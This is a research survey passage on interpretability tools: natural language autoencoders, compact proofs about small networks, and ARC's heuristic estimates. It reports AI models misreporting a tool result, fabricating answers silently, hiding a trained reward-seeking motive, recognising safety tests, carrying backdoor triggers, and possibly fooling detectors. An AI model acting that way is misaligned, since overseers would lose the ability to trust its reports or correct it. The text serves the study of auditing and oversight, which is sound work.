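Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the verbalizer's claims against the source text and found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly named the subject but also named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were still related to the text. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading descriptions for repeated themes.

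Deleting a true claim from a description also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the pattern was too noisy to test individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though one might expect this difference to reduce it.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that, for each of the four released NLAs they tested, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. In one example, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained three different names, including "Tracy Ellzell", which seems to preserve some of the surname's sound.

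Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models and found that the share of such claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a flat rate. The two groups used different models and different automatic judges, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the source text neither supports nor contradicts, so a correct statement about what the model was planning could count as a confabulation.

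### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

A description can help the reconstructor without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, regard this as a flaw in the test itself, because the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it, even if the description is wrong about what the activation does.

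Their example is a description with two parts. The first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second gives the state's purpose, which is to make bad news sound gentler. The words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, someone could remove the stated purpose, or replace it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without affecting the score. The false claim would change the score only if it changed the reconstruction, and it would raise the score if it happened to make the reconstruction more accurate.

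Šekrst and Geld find support in the deletion experiment, where removing a false claim related to the text harmed reconstruction more than removing an unrelated false one. They argue that a measure of truth would treat both as equally wrong, while a measure of closeness would favour the related claim. The experiment deleted only claims about the source text, so it did not test any statement about what the activation was for.

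The edits from "rabbit" to "mouse" and from "rewarded" to "penalized" are the obvious counterexamples, because changing the description changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words picked out states that affected the output. But they point out that the researchers learned this by changing the model's activations, and could not have learned it from the reconstruction score alone. It is also unclear whether the second edit changed a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

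This matters most when there is no other way to check a description. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a safety test without writing so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The rates were 26% for a well-known coding benchmark, 16% for a test of destructive behaviour and under 1% for ordinary use. The rates tended to fall when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and rose when they strengthened a direction associated with being tested.

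Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but a state that responded to artificial wording or benchmark formatting would do the same, so the evidence doesn't justify calling it a belief about being tested. The usual advice is to treat an NLA's description as a hypothesis and verify it by other means, but there may be no other way to verify descriptions of hidden beliefs and goals.

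They compare the problem with the reasoning that language models write out before an answer. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached the answer, although it looks like one. In some experiments, the answer often stayed the same when researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. In others, a misleading hint in the prompt changed the answer, but the written reasoning did not mention the hint. Training rewarded the answer, and a model can reach a correct answer without an accurate record. Training an NLA rewards reconstruction, which doesn't require an accurate record either. NLAs still have an advantage, because their text has to carry some information about the activation to score well, while written reasoning can accompany a correct answer without carrying any information about what produced it.

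People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable too. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these reasons were wrong because they had recorded the original choice, but there is no comparable record of a model's beliefs.

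Šekrst and Geld therefore want NLA reports to separate statements that identify an activation from statements about what it does. The second kind would remain hypotheses until researchers tested them by changing the model's activations. Reports would also include the rate of false claims about the source text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

### Private codes

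A false word can help the reconstructor. Suppose a verbalizer always writes "mirror" when a story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor learns to treat "mirror" as a sign of a lamp. The reconstruction would be accurate, but a human reader would picture a mirror instead of a lamp.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in artificial stories and marketplace scenes. He produced these texts by filling in fixed templates, so he knew the true content of every activation. To test a claim, he replaced it with a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. If it did, the reconstruction depended on that claim.

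In all five runs with the standard method, some false words mattered for reconstruction. For the affected blanks, the share of claims that mattered exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's text, the share that mattered fell from 53–89% to 8–23% for the coded words, while true claims remained useful. This suggests that the codes had developed between the verbalizer and its original reconstructor. One code used a blank that the model had not yet read when Dingeto took the activation, so the word could not have described the blank's content.

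The tests with paraphrases and French translations might miss such a code, because a reconstructor that associates "mirror" with a lamp could well do the same with "looking-glass" or "miroir". Those tests are better at finding information hidden in the form of the text than at finding false words that have acquired a new meaning.

Dingeto tested an already released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Its reconstructions were good, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected them when he replaced those claims. This figure is a minimum, because the test often misses claims that matter. It detected only 28% of topics that the activation was known to contain. Paraphrasing the text did little harm to reconstruction, but hiding the content words made it much worse, so reconstruction seemed to depend more on the general subject than on specific facts. Many of those facts may not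 have been in the activation, because a probe could recover them only about a third as accurately as the general subject.

### Telling a true claim from a near miss

Someone checking a model often needs to distinguish two accounts that differ in one detail. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates this from the easier task of matching an account to its activation. He tested both on a released NLA for the same Qwen model. The reconstructor produced an activation from each of several candidate texts, and the test selected the text whose activation was closest to the original. This favours the NLA, because the test uses the original activation, which a human reader never sees.

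Across 40 conversations, the verbalizer's text beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then rewrote each text to make one claim false. The original beat the altered versions 60.2% of the time. This comparison covered only 35 conversations, and its 95% interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

Small edits that made an account false, such as changing only "trademark" to "copyright", increased the reconstructor's error by an average of 0.06 degrees. The reconstructor already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees. The score therefore penalised rewording a true account more than making it false with a small edit.

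Denamganaï found little sign of a private dialect. Paraphrasing a description with an outside model typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of another conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. But about one paraphrase in 20 did much more damage, and nothing in the wording of these paraphrases distinguished them from the rest.

Denamganaï checked that the rival text was false but assumed that the verbalizer's original text was true. Lek and colleagues judged 93% of the claims from a released verbalizer for this Qwen model to be unsupported or contradicted, so both accounts may have been false in some pairs, which would push the result towards what guessing would produce. Denamganaï's study is also a draft and tests only claims about the conversation. True and false claims about the model's plans could be easier or harder to tell apart.

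### Proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the use of a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the best single guess is still zero, the average of left and right, and the expected squared error stays at 2. The standard method therefore gives no reward for the description, even though it is true and useful.

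Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" identifies the original as right rather than up. The reward adds up the improvement from the description over many noise levels. In this example, the reward is about one bit, as it should be, because the description rules out two of four equally likely possibilities.

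The table compares the standard method, as Lek and colleagues reran it, with Flow-NLA. Each cell lists the standard method's result first. The last column is a score out of 100 for predicting from the description whether the model answers, refuses or asks for clarification.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description | Accuracy on facts about the text | Predicting the response |
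|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% | 74.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% | 82.4 → 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% | 73.6 → 69.6 |

The descriptions became more reliable and stayed about as informative, but most of their claims still lacked support. Flow-NLA also rewards only the recovery of activations, so it may still favour a false claim that improves recovery.

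Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead. His method, RECAP, adds small predictors during training to keep chosen facts easy to read from the model's activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, the private codes disappeared, and the model's predictions were hardly any worse.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. The share of words the verbalizer stated correctly rose from 6% to about 45%. A probe on the activations was more useful for catching false claims. It ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, up from 82% without RECAP. The probe still worked when Dingeto inserted lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. But the method covers only facts selected in advance and cannot be added to a finished model without further training. Finding a fact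 in the activation also doesn't show that the model uses it.

Bazzani and Mossing made several changes to the standard method for Qwen3-8B. Their verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens. Near the end of training, it also receives a reward for claims that another language model judges to be true. This reward made claims about the text substantially more accurate, and together the changes improved most of the abilities they tested. Rewarding truth throughout training worked less well because the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

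### Audits with known answers

To explain why a model behaved as it did, an auditor needs more than an accurate summary of its input. Anthropic's researchers tested whether an NLA could help, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring system and to hide that motive. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an automated auditor had to find their common cause without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for inspecting the model.

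The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs mainly helped auditors connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors discovered. In one setting, auditors could search the text from the first stage of training, which included the documents that had introduced the motive, but not the later training data. The search worked well, and adding an NLA did not improve the results.

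Bazzani and Mossing built further tests around problems an auditor might meet. In one, they asked Qwen3-8B to look up a fact with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up an answer without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied too much between training runs to compare NLAs, but the phrases suggest that an activation can contain signs of fabrication that don't appear in the answer.

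In another test, a judge used an NLA description to predict whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the hint to see whether its answer changed, which is what the judge had to predict. Unlike most of the tests with known answers, this one is about what the model would have done under different circumstances.

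Scores on all the tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, accuracy on hints barely changed, and neither longer training nor the improved design raised it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what would have happened otherwise. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

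Performance on two other tests, about the period of a book and the methods behind mathematical answers, declined with further training even as reconstruction kept improving. As Šekrst and Geld's argument would predict, a better reconstruction is not necessarily a better explanation. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops useful information when other details improve reconstruction more.

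### What the text leaves out

The reconstructions explain 0.6–0.8 of the variance in a layer's activations, so between a fifth and two-fifths is lost in converting the activations to English and back. Some loss is inevitable because an activation in Qwen2.5-7B is a list of 3,584 numbers, or about 57,000 bits at 16 bits each, while a 200-word paragraph carries roughly 1,000 bits. An NLA can recover as much as it does only because activations follow patterns that the reconstructor has learned.

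These fractions measure variation, not importance. If the subject of a text accounted for 80% of the variation and the word "not" for 1%, a description could score 0.8 and still miss the word that reversed the text's meaning. The change from "trademark" to "copyright" shows how little a single fact can affect the score.

Some of what an explanation leaves out may be noise. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues deleted everything their formula left out and the network improved, so they had good reason to ignore it. In the couplet experiment with NLAs, the omitted part may have mattered. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The edit worked only when they added the difference to the original activation, which kept the part that the text had missed. They suggest that imperfect reconstruction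 may be why the replacement failed, but the plan may also have been stronger in another layer or spread over several tokens. In Claude Haiku 3.5, replacing the whole activation did produce "mouse" when they used the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

The variance explained also covers only the chosen layer. In the audit of the altered Haiku model, an NLA just before the middle of the network revealed the hidden motive. The output of a second NLA, two-thirds of the way through, mentioned individual habits but never the scoring system behind them.

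Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that models cannot put some of their internal information into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, may be unable to describe the trigger even when methods that examine its activations directly can detect it. An NLA could then reconstruct most of the activation but omit the trigger an auditor was looking for.

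## Proofs about a network, and estimates that stop short of proof

A proof about a network's behaviour on all inputs must account for the effects of a hidden trigger, even if nobody knows the trigger exists. Solvers can provide this certainty for single decisions. For behaviour over all inputs, the most direct proof is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. That works only for tiny networks, and it doesn't explain how they get their answers.

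In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs that rely on knowing how a network works.

### Proving that a small network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting weights, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head and none of the other layers that language models have. The networks are right on an average of 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

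The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to into the output. The 50 in the input (49, 49, 50, 49) therefore gets about 53% of the attention, and the 50 in (48, 48, 50, 48) gets about 80%. The order of the numbers has little effect, and so does the direct route from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters only if all four numbers are that small.

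Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above that network's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, which a computer runs on a particular network. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Nearly all of the proof's length is in the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations.

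The "cubic" proof uses an understanding of the mechanism to check fewer cases. The head's output is a weighted average, so mixing two harmless numbers can't distort it more than the worse of the two would alone. To cover the input (5, 12, 60, 20), the proof only has to check simpler inputs such as (5, 5, 60, 20) and (12, 12, 60, 20). It can also assume the least favourable order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because order hardly matters. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

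Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, relying on the fact that the attention score depends almost entirely on the number that receives the attention. They also need ways to add up the effects of different parts without assuming impossible combinations. Suppose two effects depend on *y*. When *y* is 1, the first is 0 and the second is 10, and when *y* is 2, the values are reversed. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues' averaging trick adds the second effect's average for each value of *y* to the first effect before taking any minimum, which gives the correct 10 here.

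The table shows averages over the 151 networks. The last column gives the number of quantities one would still have to measure to describe a network fully, if the proof's assumptions hold.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
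| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic with a crude limit on the direct route | 2 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less calculation than checking every input, and the guarantee drops by less than five percentage points. But the guarantee is an average, so it doesn't identify which inputs the networks get wrong. It allows for about 790,000 wrong answers, although the networks typically give about 13,000. The guarantee could easily still hold if a trigger affected one input in a million.

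### Using proofs to grade explanations

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention scores fitted the simplified account more closely. Researchers can therefore use a proof to measure how good an explanation is, even if they don't need the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it favors explanations that are accurate enough to give a tight bound and simple enough to give a short proof.

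*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to choose between rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine mathematical operations, such as rearrangements of four or five objects. Its new explanation led to shorter proofs with better guarantees than earlier explanations had, which suggests that the earlier ones left out part of the mechanism.

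*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the best-known example of a short algorithm in a network. Nanda and colleagues found the sines and cosines but did not explain how the layer of neurons turns them into scores of the required form. Zhong and colleagues later described the corresponding layer in a related network by listing what it does for every input. Their description is correct but, like the table for the invented digit neuron, no shorter than what it describes.

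The proofs have taught researchers less about the networks than one might hope. Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no new kind of insight, and they couldn't shorten the part about copying.

### Why the guarantees get weaker

A proof has to cover the worst case for everything its explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 1. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 10 in either direction. The proof must still allow for a total of 100 unless someone can prove that the effects cancel.

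Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the finished table of scores caused only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up.

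Each further layer can make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. In principle, nobody would then have to write a new proof by hand for each network. If the reconstruction is off by at most ε at one layer, the limit for the next layer is:

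*K*ε + *t*

Here *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and *t* is the new error the layer adds. If *K* is 2 and *t* is 0.1 for every layer, the limit on the error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and about 102 after ten. The real errors may be much smaller, but the limit has to hold in the worst case.

With current crosscoders, the method gives a useful guarantee for a single layer of neurons but not for a whole model. Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron at once. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders on a small language model that writes simple stories, with a penalty on such overlaps. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, the crosscoder retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for one trained without the penalty. The penalty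 helps with the proof because features that act separately are easier to reason about, but it doesn't stop errors from multiplying across layers.

### Assuming independence until someone finds structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the network's success. Ruling these out means proving that something has no structure, which is notoriously hard. For example, mathematicians expect 0 to make up a tenth of the digits of π, but nobody has proved it.

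ARC still wants a mathematical explanation "instead of one written in natural language", but with a looser standard than proof. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. The guess changes when somebody points out more.

ARC illustrates this with the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Without any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the guess for the sum of all 20 is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which changes the guess to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the guess back to 90, and once all 20 digits have been calculated, the guess is exact.

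Researchers often reason heuristically about networks already. If a neuron that detects curves feeds into a similar neuron in a later layer, they normally assume that no third neuron cancels the first one's effect. A proof would have to rule out such a neuron, while a heuristic explanation can leave out that possibility until someone finds one.

Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the networks that pick the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums. That is encouraging, although a proven minimum, unlike an estimate, is meant to err on the low side.

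### Counting the surprise in a circuit

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by how much surprise is left once the explanation is available. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. An explanation also has a cost of its own, because each coincidence that it points out is surprising too. The total is:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

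ARC's example is a circuit with eight true/false inputs. In the top half, seven AND and OR gates, in layers of four, two and one, combine the inputs in pairs into a single value. The bottom half does the same with the same inputs and its own gates. A final gate combines the two resulting values. Some wires also have NOT gates, which reverse the value. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

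With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE. That makes 256 bits of surprise.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR of two random values is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The total falls to 107.25 bits.

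The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire into a gate in the top half pairs with one in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate form another pair, which makes 15 pairs. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the other seven, both wires have one or neither does. Accounting for this pattern takes 15 bits, or 16 with the final OR.

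The paired wires from the inputs therefore always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. The explanation still treats each gate as a random choice between AND and OR. Paired gates of different kinds keep their outputs opposite, but the relationship disappears on average when the gates are of the same kind, so the correlation halves with each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. Both halves of the circuit are then FALSE with probability 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.21875, so the circuit outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or 91.17 bits, which brings the total to 107.17 bits.

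The last step is to notice that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. That takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. By a standard rule of logic, NOT (*a* AND *b*) is the same as (NOT *a*) OR (NOT *b*). The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
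|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| … and the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| … and each AND is paired with an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the final explanation is a proof. It depends on the pattern of NOT gates, even though that pattern reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A search that kept only large improvements could have dropped the pattern, much as beam search dropped parts of the best formulas for neurons.

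A much shorter description of what the circuit does is "it always outputs TRUE", but that doesn't explain why this arrangement of gates does so. ARC chose the top half of the circuit at random and negated it to make the bottom half, so there should be no further pattern to find unless one arose by accident.

### What a revisable estimate is worth

These totals depend on what else the circuit could have been, which ARC calls the reference class. The example's author concedes that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem is unresolved. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit only because he considered just AND and OR gates. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take four bits.

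The choice can also change which explanation looks better. Suppose that only a tenth of wires normally had a NOT gate. The pattern of NOT gates would then take about 22 bits instead of 15, and the total would be about 114, worse than only noticing the final OR. The full explanation would still be the best by far, at about 30 bits. But there is no agreed list of what else a trained network could have been, and its best explanation may not lead by such a wide margin.

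ARC has also tried to state the rules that a sound estimator should follow. One natural rule is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its own errors, since it could then correct them in advance. ARC gave up one formal version of this rule after running into obstacles even with small, simple sets of arguments, and left open what the right version is.

A proven minimum of 95.3% remains true whatever anyone later discovers about the network, but a heuristic estimate may turn out to be too high. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how wrong such an estimate can be. A simple argument suggests that a function's average output is 0, but the function outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. ARC's kind of estimator would count those 100 outputs and use an average of 0 for the rest, because nobody has given a reason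 why the other inputs should behave the same way. If the function does always output 1, sampling is right, and ARC's estimate stays close to 0 until someone explains why it does.

ARC believes that a short explanation always exists in such cases. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) formalize a related idea in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They consider a property that a random network would almost never have. The conjecture is that every network with the property has a reasonably short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that 99% of random networks have no explanation that would pass the check. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

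Even if a short explanation exists, someone has to find it. An estimate that ignores a hidden trigger is as misleading as an English description that omits it. ARC hopes to avoid this by searching thoroughly for structure. It expects to have to build the explanation while the network is training, so that the explanation can take into account how a backdoor got there.

### Estimates without running the network

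In 2025, ARC set itself the more concrete target of deriving estimates from a network's structure that are at least as accurate as those from running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computing. An explanation could meet this target just by containing the right answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions.

These estimates are attractive mainly for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure it. Someone who knows the three conditions can measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

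Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, reached the target for plain multilayer networks with random weights. Their method calculates how the activations in each layer vary across all inputs, without running the network on any input. For example, suppose a neuron computes max(0, 3*a* + 4*b*), where *a* and *b* are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum 3*a* + 4*b* then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), about 2. For later layers, the method also tracks how neurons vary together, in pairs or, for more accuracy, in larger groups.

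For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. With as much computing as 5,695 random runs, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many random runs would almost certainly miss such an event.

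These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the programs often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has made a serious effort to speed them up.

The bigger limitation is that the weights are random. ARC calls the result part of the "base case" of its plan and expects trained networks to be much harder, because training can make complicated relationships among many neurons important. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with a single trained layer. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights as difficult test cases for complete explanations of networks. *AlgZoo* suggests that researchers will probably need to find networks with a few hundred weights easy to explain before they can fully understand language models with billions.

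In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director says he thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time.

Even if ARC succeeds, people might not be able to read its explanations. ARC expects them to be in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network and just as hard to understand. An algorithm would use them to estimate, for example, the probability of a disaster. Someone who wanted to know why the network behaves as it does would still need another explanation.

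### The dispute over formal verification

Supporters of formal verification can reply that ARC has yet to match what proofs have achieved. Gross and colleagues proved guarantees for trained networks that pick the largest number. Apart from an estimate for those same networks, ARC's best results are for random ones. Developers can also train systems to be easier to verify, which was the purpose of the penalty on overlapping features.

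*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies both approaches to the explanations themselves. It first shows how unstable the active features can be, both in sparse autoencoders and in transcoders, which are similar networks that each imitate one layer of neurons. In one example, the strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a small change in wording they concerned workplace culture. An auditor relying on the features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

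Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on how far the imitation can depart from the real layer when synonyms replace words. For an early layer of GPT-2, the limit was about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the model's own activations. The limits were larger in later layers. The errors they found by searching for bad cases were also larger there, so their proof method wasn't the only cause of the larger limits.

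Training a GPT-2 autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. But only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features were certain to stay among the strongest after rewording. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of the sentences in which a single word was replaced with a synonym.

Each of these guarantees covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff want to follow a whole set of reworded sentences through the model from beginning to end, but current verifiers can't do that even for models this small. The evidence so far supports ARC's doubts about proofs for entire language models, but not a general case against proofs for small networks and single layers.

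A theorem also needs an exact statement of what the network should do and on which inputs, which larger computers and better proof methods would not provide. "Never help anyone make a weapon" is too vague, unlike "output the largest of four numbers". Someone could train a second network to recognise dangerous answers, then prove that the first network never produces an answer that the second one flags. But if the second network misses some dangerous answers, the first could still produce them, even if the proof is flawless. ARC's estimates have the same weakness. ARC accepts that any such detector would be imperfect, and that a model more capable than the detector might learn to fool it.

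## Turning a verbal explanation into a testable claim

Proofs and estimates need an exact statement, but people who study a network usually start with a sentence in English. One way to combine the two is to use verbal descriptions to form hypotheses about what a network is doing and formal statements to test them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose this workflow for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), whose text is a convenient source of hypotheses to check with slower methods.

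### A tool result that the model ignored

One of their examples comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. According to the model's instructions, the user could not see tool results, but the model had to report them accurately. The model answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number.

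The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's. They mentioned deception and an incorrect result only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

They checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. The estimates use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a value changes slightly. If a feature's activation is 4 and each extra unit would raise an answer's score by 0.5, the feature's estimated contribution is 2.

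The graph included features for "ends with 91" that were active while the model read the problem, which supports the claim about an early answer. It also indicated that the model used both numbers when it replied but relied more on its own, so the tool's result had some influence, contrary to the phrase "instead of".

This correction changes what the explanation predicts. If the model simply repeats its early answer, changing the tool's result should make no difference. If the two numbers compete, weakening the early answer could make the model report 492. An attribution graph can only estimate such effects, because the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of a large one. A researcher could test them more directly with an interchange intervention, inserting the early answer from a problem whose solution is 387 and checking whether the reply moves towards 387.

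The graph did not test the conclusion about deception because it had no variable for an intention. For that conclusion, the researchers relied on where in the reply the NLA had mentioned deception.

### Three ways to fix what a sentence claims

Researchers have three main ways to decide what a sentence claims before they test it, and each loses part of the original meaning.

The simplest way to make a verbal explanation testable is to treat it as the set of inputs it covers. Huang and colleagues interpret "years between 2000 and 2003" as a set of strings that includes "2000" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002". The full set is infinite, so they test a finite sample. The choice of sample matters because a test with only four-digit years would not reveal that a neuron ignores the longer phrase. Once the sample is fixed, anyone can count the errors. But this method treats two descriptions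 that cover the same inputs as the same claim, even if they suggest different computations, as "the number 2" and "even prime numbers" do. It also can't represent words such as "mostly" and "strongly", because an input is either in the set or outside it.

We can instead define a description's meaning as whatever a particular reader model predicts from it. GPT-4 was the reader when it predicted neurons' activations, and the reconstructor is the reader in an NLA. This method keeps shades of meaning, since a reader can predict a high activation for pizza and a lower one for lasagne without a strict cutoff. But replacing the reader can change the prediction made from the same sentence. A reader trained together with the writer may also interpret a word differently from people, as in the example where "mirror" stood for a lamp. The method doesn't test any part of a sentence that has no effect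 on the prediction, such as a remark about a feature's purpose.

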